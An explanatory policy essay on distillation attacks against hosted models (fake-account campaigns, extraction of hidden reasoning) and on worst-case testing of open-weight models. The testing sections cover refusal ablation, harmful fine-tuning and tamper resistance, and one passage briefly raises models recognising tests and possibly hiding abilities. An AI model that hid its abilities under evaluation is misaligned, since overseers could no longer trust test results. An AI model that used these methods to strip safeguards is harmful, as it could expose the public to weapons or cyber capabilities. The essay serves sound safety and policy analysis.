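Reasoning, programming and the use of software tools seem to transfer well. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company's own experiments produced significant gains in these areas with fewer exchanges (each a request and its reply) than the accused companies collected. Anthropic also found that distillation can help a student model achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. Its explanation is that better general reasoning improves performance on nearly every task. It gives no figures for the effect, so it is hard to say how worrying this is.

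A teacher model's safeguards transfer poorly to a student trained on its outputs. The student doesn't get the provider's filters or monitoring. It could learn to refuse harmful requests if its training data included the teacher's refusals, but a developer collecting useful answers has little reason to keep those. Skills should be harder to copy, though, if the safeguards prevent the teacher from showing them.

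Stealing the weights avoids most of these limits. A thief has the whole model, including any abilities that the hosted service blocks, and can run it without further training. A distiller has only the service's outputs, needs a good student model and enough computing power to train it, and usually ends up with a weaker model. The provider also has a better chance of interrupting a distiller, because collecting millions of answers takes weeks.

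### The accusations

The first prominent case involved DeepSeek's R1, in early 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of bypassing its protections to obtain hidden reasoning traces, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. A year later, in a memo to a US House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work, TechInformed reports.

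Anthropic has published the most detailed claims. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic told US senators Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million more exchanges. Anthropic's September report covered seven Chinese companies. One of them, Z.AI, which Anthropic calls by its Chinese name, Zhipu, helped write the risk framework for open-weight models discussed earlier.

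| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Z.AI | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
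| SenseTime | Not named | No figure |

These figures measure traffic, not training data. Anthropic says Z.AI used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up outputs it had already collected. Anthropic also says that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's replies as if they came from its Kimi models. Moonshot allegedly saved some of those exchanges for training, but Anthropic doesn't know how much any company eventually used in total.

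Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence, using network addresses, account information and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It says it caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training, and that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its launch. But outsiders can't inspect the underlying records, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter.

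The claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 are weaker. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Anthropic's September report only partly supports Kratsios's claim. It accuses Moonshot of distillation, but mainly from Opus models, and the one attempt on Fable that it describes came from Z.AI.

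On 30 September, OpenAI made its own accusation in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an effort, first seen in early July, to extract its models' protected reasoning. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company tied part of the effort to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, so a campaign that began that month probably contributed little to the model.

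### The replies from China

China's commerce ministry said the US government's accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment by the time of publication. It quotes Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime. He called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation is common throughout the industry.

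Tian is right that the technique is common, but that doesn't address the charge of using fake accounts. The ministry's denial is more direct, but it is too general to rebut specific claims about account records. Anthropic's summary of those records isn't enough to prove the claims either.

### Countermeasures

Providers try to make their outputs less useful for training and to catch people who collect them for that purpose. They summarise or hide reasoning traces, look for coordinated behaviour across many accounts, check customers' identities and share information with other companies. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have reduced the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. According to O'Shei, one kind of attempt to extract hidden reasoning in OpenAI's internal tests succeeded 54.0% of the time against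 GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

These are large improvements, but they may not be enough. A 99% cut to a campaign the size of Alibaba's would still leave about 1.5 million exchanges, ten times as many as Anthropic accused DeepSeek of collecting in February. The accused companies also adapt. When Anthropic banned one pool of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another.

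*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, September 2026) points out that researchers usually test a defence straight after distillation, although a real copier would keep training the student. In the paper's experiments, some defences that looked effective failed once the student went through reinforcement learning. Students trained on easily available outputs then improved as much as those trained on full hidden traces. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that exact traces are better than summaries, but OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning, which might explain the difference. If so, hiding the traces mainly raises a copier's costs.

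Stronger defences also burden honest customers. O'Shei objects that people who run AI agents need to see their agents' reasoning, because it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee in April that companies have had mixed success in preventing misuse and have to balance prevention against keeping their products easy to use.

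### Kimi K3's missing exploit skills

Kimi K3 is strong on general tests. But when British and American government institutes gave it 41 browser flaws to exploit, it didn't gain full control in any of them, while the leading US models did in 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the gap. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a company that trained on Claude's outputs would collect many examples of ordinary programming but very few of exploit development. The institutes tested the US models with these filters off, so they measured skills that a distiller could hardly have seen.

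Z.AI's alleged behaviour fits this explanation. Anthropic says the company tried to copy Fable's cyber skills before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It says Z.AI employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they thought the safeguards were weaker. This suggests that filters can hold back a distiller, but also that a distiller can switch to whichever capable model has the weakest filters.

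Kimi K3 may instead have done poorly because Moonshot had less computing power or didn't train the model much on hacking. Z.AI's earlier GLM-5.2 did even worse on the same tests, so the weakness isn't limited to one model. The Decoder's explanation also assumes that Moonshot relied heavily on Claude, which is unproven, and it fits poorly with Anthropic's finding that dangerous abilities can emerge from unrelated exchanges. Both the explanation and the finding could be true if general reasoning helps a student model with simple attacks but the hardest ones require specific training.

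A provider could test whether its filters keep a student model from learning the teacher's skill at exploits. It would train one copy of the student on outputs from the teacher with the filters on, and a second copy on the same number of outputs with the filters off. A third copy would get no teacher outputs. If the first two did equally well at ordinary programming but only the second was good at exploits, the filters would be the likely cause. Moonshot could help by disclosing what it trained Kimi K3 on.

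Outsiders can run a different check because Kimi K3's weights are public. They could fine-tune it on a modest number of exploit examples and see whether it catches up. This wouldn't show where its general skills came from. But if it improved quickly, the low score would be little reassurance, since an attacker could fine-tune it the same way.

### What withdrawal leaves behind

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer in the world after the US government restricted foreign access to them. This withdrawal was about as complete as possible, but it could not affect other models already trained on the two models' answers. If one of those other models has public weights, some of the hosted models' capabilities can no longer be recalled.

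The copy may also be easier to misuse than the original. Kimi K3 helped the government testers with hacking tasks without refusing. Whether or not Kimi K3 is a copy, its behavior shows why a company that publishes a distilled model has to test that model rather than rely on the original's safety results.

Testing a hosted model is also somewhat more valuable if someone might copy it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone distils the hosted model from the earlier invented example into an open-weight model that does 30% as much harm per month for 24 months. This adds the equivalent of 0.2 × 0.3 × 24, or about 1.4 months, to the original half-month of exposure. A test that catches 40% of dangers could then prevent about 3.9 units of harm, compared with 1 if nobody copies the model.

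That assumes the provider's fix also keeps the danger out of the copy. If The Decoder is right about Kimi K3, good filters keep some of it out, and a provider should test them before launch because it can't take back the outputs that get past them. If a copy picks up dangerous skills mostly by learning general reasoning, filtering a few subjects won't help much, and the provider would have to limit who can use the model. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against its restricted Mythos models.

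### How much distillation explains

Anthropic argues that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures don't measure this dependence.

Good evidence suggests that distillation is only part of the explanation. The quick reproductions of R1's published method showed that a developer can teach a model to reason without a stronger teacher. Distillation also requires a capable student model to begin with, and a company can't build one from a few million conversations. Some of the help that Anthropic describes wasn't distillation. Alibaba allegedly used Claude to work on its training systems and research, as a software company might use any coding assistant.

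Distillation could still save months for a developer that is behind. It provides worked examples that would be expensive to produce, and MiniMax's alleged switch to a new Claude model within a day suggests that the company valued them.

Two developments could clarify how important distillation is. If it is a major cause of fast following, and the new defences have really cut harvesting by 90% or more, Chinese models should start to fall further behind. It is too early to see this, partly because models already in training can use data collected before the cut. The second development is how quickly open-weight developers match Mythos's cyber skills. If they do so about as quickly as they matched those of widely available models, access to the leading model's outputs probably isn't essential.

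For now, it seems likely that distillation shortens the lag, but that most of a follower's ability comes from its own training and from published research. Stopping distillation completely would therefore give defenders more time, but probably wouldn't keep a capability from spreading.

### The US government's response

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency and other US agencies published an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes. The US government had previously accused one company.

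Anthropic also wants the government to keep restricting exports of advanced chips, since a company needs chips to train on what it collects. This is reasonable, but a chip shortage will hold copying back less if copying is cheap, and Anthropic says that distillation lets companies acquire abilities at a fraction of the usual cost.

Restricting access to the models themselves is difficult in a different way. The June order required a licence before any foreign person, including those living in the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it shut everyone out. A narrower rule would be easier on customers but easier to evade. Most of the 5,380 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic links to Moonshot appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* is pessimistic about the whole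 effort. Khawam thinks export controls can still help, but only if governments apply them at the right points.

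## How to test a model that others will modify

Anyone can download an open-weight model and modify it directly. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore needs to know what the model could do after a capable person has tried to make it dangerous. In worst-case testing, the developer modifies the model as an attacker would and measures the result before release.

### Why testing the shipped model isn't enough

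Developers of open-weight models have often estimated possible harm by measuring how often the model refuses unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that this covers only the version the developer releases. A model that refuses every question about making a pathogen scores zero on a test of that subject, no matter how much relevant knowledge its weights contain.

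A test of the shipped model therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model can do, because an attacker who removes the refusals, trains the model further or connects it to better tools may get much more from it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that the models in use differ more from the tested model with each generation of derivatives, because no mechanism ensures that anyone evaluates a derivative before people use it.

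Few developers report worst-case tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines has since tested modified versions of Inkling. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes the practice as uncommon and says it remains unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously.

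### The steps of a worst-case test

The tester starts by choosing a threat and an attacker. Whether a model could help someone build a weapon depends on who that person is and what they already have. Zhang proposes specifying six of the attacker's attributes in advance: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Medical researchers similarly commit to an analysis plan before a trial so that they can't choose a convenient method after seeing the results. Without such a commitment, a developer that got an alarming result could dismiss it by deciding that the attacker was unrealistically strong.

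The tester then stops the model from refusing, since a refusal could hide an ability. The tester can fine-tune the model to comply or use refusal ablation, which alters the weights to suppress the internal pattern that accompanies refusals. Modifying a model badly can damage it and make it look safer than it is, so the tester also has to check its general abilities. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while refusal ablation had little effect on it.

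Next, the tester trains the model for the dangerous task, usually on harmless material that requires similar skills, to estimate how much ability an attacker could add. This also gives some idea of how hard the attack would be, because assembling good training material can require expertise that a novice lacks.

The model then needs a scaffold, the software that lets it do things like search the web, run programs and keep track of a long task. The choice of scaffold can noticeably change the score. In *RoadmapBench* (2026), a test of long programming tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 7.9 percentage points higher with one scaffold than with another, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost the same with both. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) recommends trying at least one alternative scaffold, which takes little extra work and can show whether a result depends on the first.

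Finally, the tester compares the modified model with human experts, to judge roughly whether its skill is high enough to matter, and with other open-weight models, to see whether the release would add anything to what people can already download. The second comparison is fully fair only if the tester modifies the other models in the same way, which can be expensive.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

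In July 2025 OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss for more safety testing, according to Petropoulos and colleagues. Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, describe the test in detail. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure and perhaps several million dollars to spend on computing. This attacker could collect specialised data and do substantial further training, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

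The researchers trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, with OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology and another for cyber attack. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI's safety policy tracks, because the model was not close to the policy's "High" threshold for it and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

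For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions and data. They also trained it to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, the task where it had trailed human experts the most in early tests. The results below come from both the paper and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Biology test | Expert score | Modified gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
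| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% for a strong individual expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the higher benchmark | Below both |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% for a strong individual expert | Below |

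The model was good at answering written questions but worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. Most of the improvement from the malicious training came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Having the model answer a question many times and choosing the most common answer didn't help.

The paper compares the modified gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below its High threshold. For biology, a model crosses that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3 on every biology test except the multiple-choice one, where it scored one point higher. In the model card, which used the final release version of gpt-oss, o3 came first on that test too.

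SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser. Two stronger open-weight models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out partway through the project. OpenAI compared them with gpt-oss itself and found they were competitive with the modified version. Releasing gpt-oss therefore added less to what attackers could download than it would have a few weeks earlier, though the model was no less capable.

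For cyber attack, the researchers trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. On professional-level challenges kept out of training, the model improved by less than the margin of error and scored 3 points below o3. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on any of five simulated computer networks without hints.

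The model mostly failed because it managed its time badly, misused tools and abandoned promising approaches, problems that have little to do with cybersecurity. More attempts would have helped, but the researchers estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching for flaws in open-source code might be able to make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably attract attention.

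These cyber results are reassuring about gpt-oss in the summer of 2025 but are weak evidence about newer models. Lee's 2026 experiments, described earlier, showed that GLM 5.3 could write working attacks on Firefox. A model that already handles long tasks well might gain much more from specialised training than gpt-oss did.

Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss malicious training but didn't give the same training to the other open-weight models they compared it with. If anything, this made gpt-oss look worse by comparison, so their conclusion that it added little risk is more convincing. The absolute results are less certain because the malicious training used a fairly small dataset with no real-world flaws unknown to defenders, the scaffolds were simple, and the researchers did not try putting back the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered from the original training data. A determined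 attacker might therefore have got more out of the model than they did.

### The outside review and the decision to release

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI reports acting on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers labelled most urgent. The changes included a new test of laboratory troubleshooting and more training on finding mistakes in procedures.

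In its review, METR (2025) could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not evaluate whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It also wasn't asked to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. For example, a biology company might do major retraining for legitimate reasons and publish a model that others could misuse. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account of the review, and it removed a reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request. It says the approval process did not change its conclusions.

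METR considered five of its six urgent recommendations implemented. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for deciding when a model has reached High capability. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not disclose them or its reasons for them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss was generally less capable than o3, but they can't see how close o3 was to the threshold, so it is hard for them to judge how much room for error OpenAI left.

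OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model didn't reach High capability in biology or cyber attack, and the company published the weights on 5 August 2025. Despite its limits, the test was much more informative than a refusal rate. It also gave other developers a method to copy and gave outsiders specific results to question.

### The safety gap grows with model size

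Dombrowski and colleagues built a cheaper test that measures only what happens when someone removes a model's safeguards. They define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between the shipped model and the same model without its safeguards. Testing this directly would require a set of truly dangerous questions with correct answers, which would itself be dangerous to publish. They multiply two separate measurements instead:

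Effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of harmless questions that require related knowledge. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model tries to answer. The researchers measured both on Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. On biology, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. The shipped models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while models without safeguards complied with up to 95%.

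Suppose removing the safeguards raises compliance from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest model. The small model's score then rises from about 0.03 to 0.52, and the large model's from 0.04 to 0.81. The shipped versions look almost equally safe, but the gap between the shipped and modified versions is about 0.50 for the small model and 0.77 for the large one. Larger models have more knowledge for an attacker to uncover, so tests of the shipped version become more misleading as models grow.

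Removing the safeguards had little effect on accuracy, which suggests that Meta's safety training had mainly suppressed dangerous answers without removing the knowledge behind them. The researchers needed only 51 examples for their harmful fine-tuning. They found a similar pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, but two model families aren't enough to show that it holds generally.

The score is also a crude measure of danger. A model, like a person, can know a lot about biology and still be unable to carry out an experiment. The toolkit also doesn't train the model for dangerous tasks, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It is most useful as a quick check of what is already in the weights.

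### Safeguards meant to survive modification

If refusals are easy to remove, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Many researchers have tried to remove this knowledge after training or to make refusals harder to undo, but their results are hard to compare because they test their defences in different ways. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a shared set of attacks for testing these defences, including fine-tuning in several languages and direct changes to a model's internal activity.

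Filtering the training data has produced more promising results. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without text about potentially dangerous biology. A simple program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. One version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training documents. In another, used for the final part of training, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents and put back those that seemed harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

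The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also resisted fine-tuning on text related to biological threats for up to 10,000 steps (small updates to the weights) and 300 million tokens (short pieces of text). The other defences the researchers tested, which they had added after training, resisted less than a tenth as much.

This is a large improvement over refusals, but it wouldn't stop the attacker in OpenAI's test. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000 steps cost around $200. The 300 million tokens were only about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train each model. Each step would cost more with a larger model, but nobody has rigorously studied how the number of steps needed changes with model size. Finding enough suitable text might be a bigger obstacle than paying for computing power, although Casper and colleagues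 say it is unclear how big an obstacle it would be.

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. The company filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. But the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced this way. Halving a dataset may leave plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. Larger models may also need stricter filtering because they can learn more from the same text. Filtering is even harder in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

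Filtering also doesn't stop an attacker from supplying the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped against this, but none of the defences they tried withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. A developer that relies on filtering should therefore test the model with access to a search tool and relevant documents, or it will overestimate the protection.

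### What worst-case tests miss

A released model can become more capable even if nobody changes its weights. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), scaffolds built by stronger AI models raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 0.488 to 0.750 and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 0.761 to 0.871. The paper suggests that scaffolds mainly help a model use abilities it already has but doesn't use reliably. They might help less on dangerous tasks, but the result shows how much a test with a basic scaffold can underestimate a model.

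The evidence is mixed on whether this problem will go away as models improve. The stronger model gained less in that experiment, and in *RoadmapBench* the strongest models were the least affected by the choice of scaffold. But *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* found that among Anthropic's models, the difference between scaffolds grew with the model's capability on harder tasks.

New training methods can also make an old model more capable. Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, and the following month DeepSeek published a version trained on R1's outputs to reason better. Meta could not have included R1 in its tests because DeepSeek hadn't released it yet. A provider can retest a hosted model when better tools or methods appear, but a developer of open weights has to allow for these improvements beforehand. For example, if the developer considers a score of 60% on some test too dangerous and expects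 later improvements to add up to 15 points, it shouldn't publish a model that scores 45% or more. Nobody can reliably predict how large the improvements will be, but a developer that makes no allowance for them is in effect assuming there will be none.

Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) examined 15 models with up to 70 billion weights and found internal signals that distinguished tests from ordinary use. These signals grew stronger with model size. A model would need some such signal to hide its abilities deliberately, though the study doesn't show that these models did so. Training a model to succeed at a dangerous task may reduce the problem, since the training rewards it for showing what it can do, but it would be unwise to assume that this always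 works.

Testing a model on its own can also miss how its release affects other models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Releasing an open-weight model could therefore weaken the safeguards of a hosted service, even if the open model itself isn't very dangerous.

Outsiders could catch some of what a developer misses, but they need enough access. An auditor who can only send a model questions can't fine-tune it or examine its internal activity. The UK AI Security Institute considers full-access audits and training data filtering the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risks. For the gpt-oss review, METR says it worked from a draft paper, descriptions of the training data and transcripts of tests on another modified model, o4-mini. After release, anyone with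 suitable hardware can test the weights as thoroughly as they like, but by then their findings can only improve decisions about later models.

### Matching the effort to the risk

Testing every open-weight model as thoroughly as OpenAI tested gpt-oss would be wasteful. Many are small or far less capable than models already available, and their developers may be universities or start-ups with little money. Paskov and colleagues call for proportional evaluation, which adjusts testing to the particular risks of open weights.

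*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* says that when two evaluations are equally effective, a regulator should require the less burdensome one. This rule is difficult to apply because researchers first have to establish which evaluations are equally effective. The paper therefore calls for researchers who develop evaluations to document how much each one reveals and how much it costs to run.

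In the gpt-oss tests, removing refusals and adding a browser accounted for most of the gain in biology, so a developer could start with these steps, which take relatively few resources. The Safety Gap Toolkit can remove safeguards from models with up to about 300 billion weights on a single machine with eight H100 chips. If the modified model is still far below existing open-weight models and any dangerous threshold, the developer could reasonably stop there. If it comes close to either, the developer should go on to specialised training, better scaffolds and comparisons with human experts.

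Developers should also test later versions of a model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls for developers to repeat the relevant tests after a significant change to the training data, training methods, model architecture or tools. For example, a developer shouldn't reuse last year's biology test results for a new version just because it has the same number of weights.

The first test has to be able to detect the danger it screens for. A multiple-choice quiz could wrongly clear a model that answers few factual questions about cybersecurity correctly but is very good at trying attacks and learning from its mistakes. Even the first test for cyberattack risk should therefore include some practical tasks.

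Worst-case testing also creates a risk, because the tester has to build the kind of model it fears an attacker might build. OpenAI did not release its modified versions of gpt-oss, but someone could still steal or leak such a model. A small developer with weak security might do better to pay a well-protected outside evaluator to build and test the dangerous version.

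## The marginal-risk reply

Many defenders of open-weight models think the case for stricter testing focuses on the wrong risk. They would judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people could already do. Attackers already have search engines, hacking tools, closed models and earlier open ones. On this view, if a new model gives them nothing new, it hardly matters that nobody can recall the weights.

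### Six steps for estimating what a release adds

The best-known version of the idea comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The group was mostly academic but included employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which have an interest in open models. They propose six steps for assessing one kind of misuse at a time. One of their examples is automated vulnerability detection, which means using software to find security flaws in other software:

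1. Identify the threat. The attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or states, and they would use a model to search for flaws automatically.
2. Describe the risk without open models. Attackers already had tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected inputs until something breaks.
3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools on their own software, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.
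4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded at this with an open model. A provider can monitor a closed model, but searching for flaws is often legitimate, so it may not recognise the attackers.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against any new risk. Language models can help here too, for example by letting a fuzzer check more of a program.
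6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low in early 2024. Their sixth step makes it easy to check whether that conclusion still holds. GLM 5.3's cheap attacks on Firefox cast doubt on the assumption about attack and defence. The assumption about access is better supported, since Anthropic offered Mythos to selected defenders and kept it from the public. Someone repeating the analysis today might still find that a particular release adds little risk, but they couldn't rely on the 2024 conclusion.

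The framework doesn't always support openness. When the researchers applied it to fake sexual images of real people, they found considerable marginal risk. Users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, run it on a laptop or phone, and easily get round its safeguards. Making such images with photo-editing software had required much more skill.

Kapoor and colleagues also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left steps out. They said the omissions didn't make the studies wrong, but none of the six was enough by itself to show that open models increase risk. An incomplete study doesn't show that a release is safe either. They acknowledge that their framework can't weigh risks against benefits or account for dangers that nobody has thought of. The second gap is serious here because the case for testing starts from dangers that a developer hasn't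 noticed.

### The US government's position in 2024

The idea soon influenced US policy. In its 2024 report, NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater for advanced models with public weights than for similar closed models, and greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or much smaller AI models. Future releases also had to add to the risk from weights that were already public. NTIA found this hard to assess on the evidence it had, and recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being.

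That was a judgement about the models of 2024, and two of NTIA's caveats have held up better than its recommendation. The agency warned that it isn't necessarily wise to distribute an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems exist. It also pointed out that researchers mostly study models after release, so evidence that would justify a restriction might arrive too late. Developers can avoid part of this problem by testing their own models before release.

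### How the reply changes the numbers

In the earlier invented example, a test prevents 48 units of harm from public weights, but the delay loses 20 units of benefit. Suppose 90% of the harm would happen anyway because attackers would use another model. The test then prevents only 4.8 units, and the developer should skip it. The test breaks even when about 58% of the harm would happen anyway. Someone making the marginal-risk reply can therefore defeat the argument for a particular test while accepting that the release is irreversible.

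But the same reasoning applies to the benefits. If attackers can easily switch to another model, honest users probably can too. If they could get 90% of the lost benefit that way, the delay would lose only 2 units of benefit, and the test, which prevents 4.8 units of harm, would be worth running. The reply succeeds only if the harm is considerably easier to get from other models than the benefit is.

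A model is sometimes harder for legitimate users to replace than for attackers. A hospital might need a model that handles a particular language well, while an attacker can use whichever model is best at hacking. In other cases, both groups can replace the model about equally easily. Apart from any loss to users, a delay for testing can hurt the developer, because customers who switch to a rival may not come back. A company can therefore have a strong commercial reason to skip a test that would benefit society.

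### The decision to publish Inkling

Thinking Machines based a model release on marginal risk. Its founder, Mira Murati, was at OpenAI when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) suggests she may now be deciding what to publish case by case. The company released Inkling's weights on 15 July 2026 and Inkling-Small's on 30 July.

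Neither model was among the most capable available, so Thinking Machines mainly asked whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It recognised that a model can add risk without being more capable than its predecessors. Inkling, for example, accepts images and audio as well as text and is designed for easy customisation, so the company also considered whether these features would make harmful abilities easier to use.

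The company's internal evaluations covered weapons and cyber attacks, general misuse, and harmful prompts in 17 languages across text, images and audio. It paired those prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, to check that the models weren't refusing everything. Both models' results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations also had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including ones about suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous cyber and weapons-related abilities, while Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The third kind of test was the fine-tuning study described earlier. The company concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk.

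General test scores make this plausible. The figures below come from Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), which compares Inkling with five open-weight models and three closed ones.

| Test | Inkling | Best open-weight model compared | Best closed model compared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only (expert questions in many fields) | 29.7% | 40.1% (GLM 5.2) | 53.3% (Claude Fable 5) |
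| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 54.3% | 62.1% (GLM 5.2) | 80.0% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 63.8% | 82.7% (GLM 5.2) | 89.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

An attacker who wanted the most capable open model would apparently have had little reason to choose Inkling over GLM 5.2. General scores don't rule out added risk, though, because a model can trail in most subjects and still lead in a dangerous one. The model card gives the conclusion of the weapons and cyber tests but not the scores, so readers can't tell from it how close the comparison was or how much added risk would have counted as "material".

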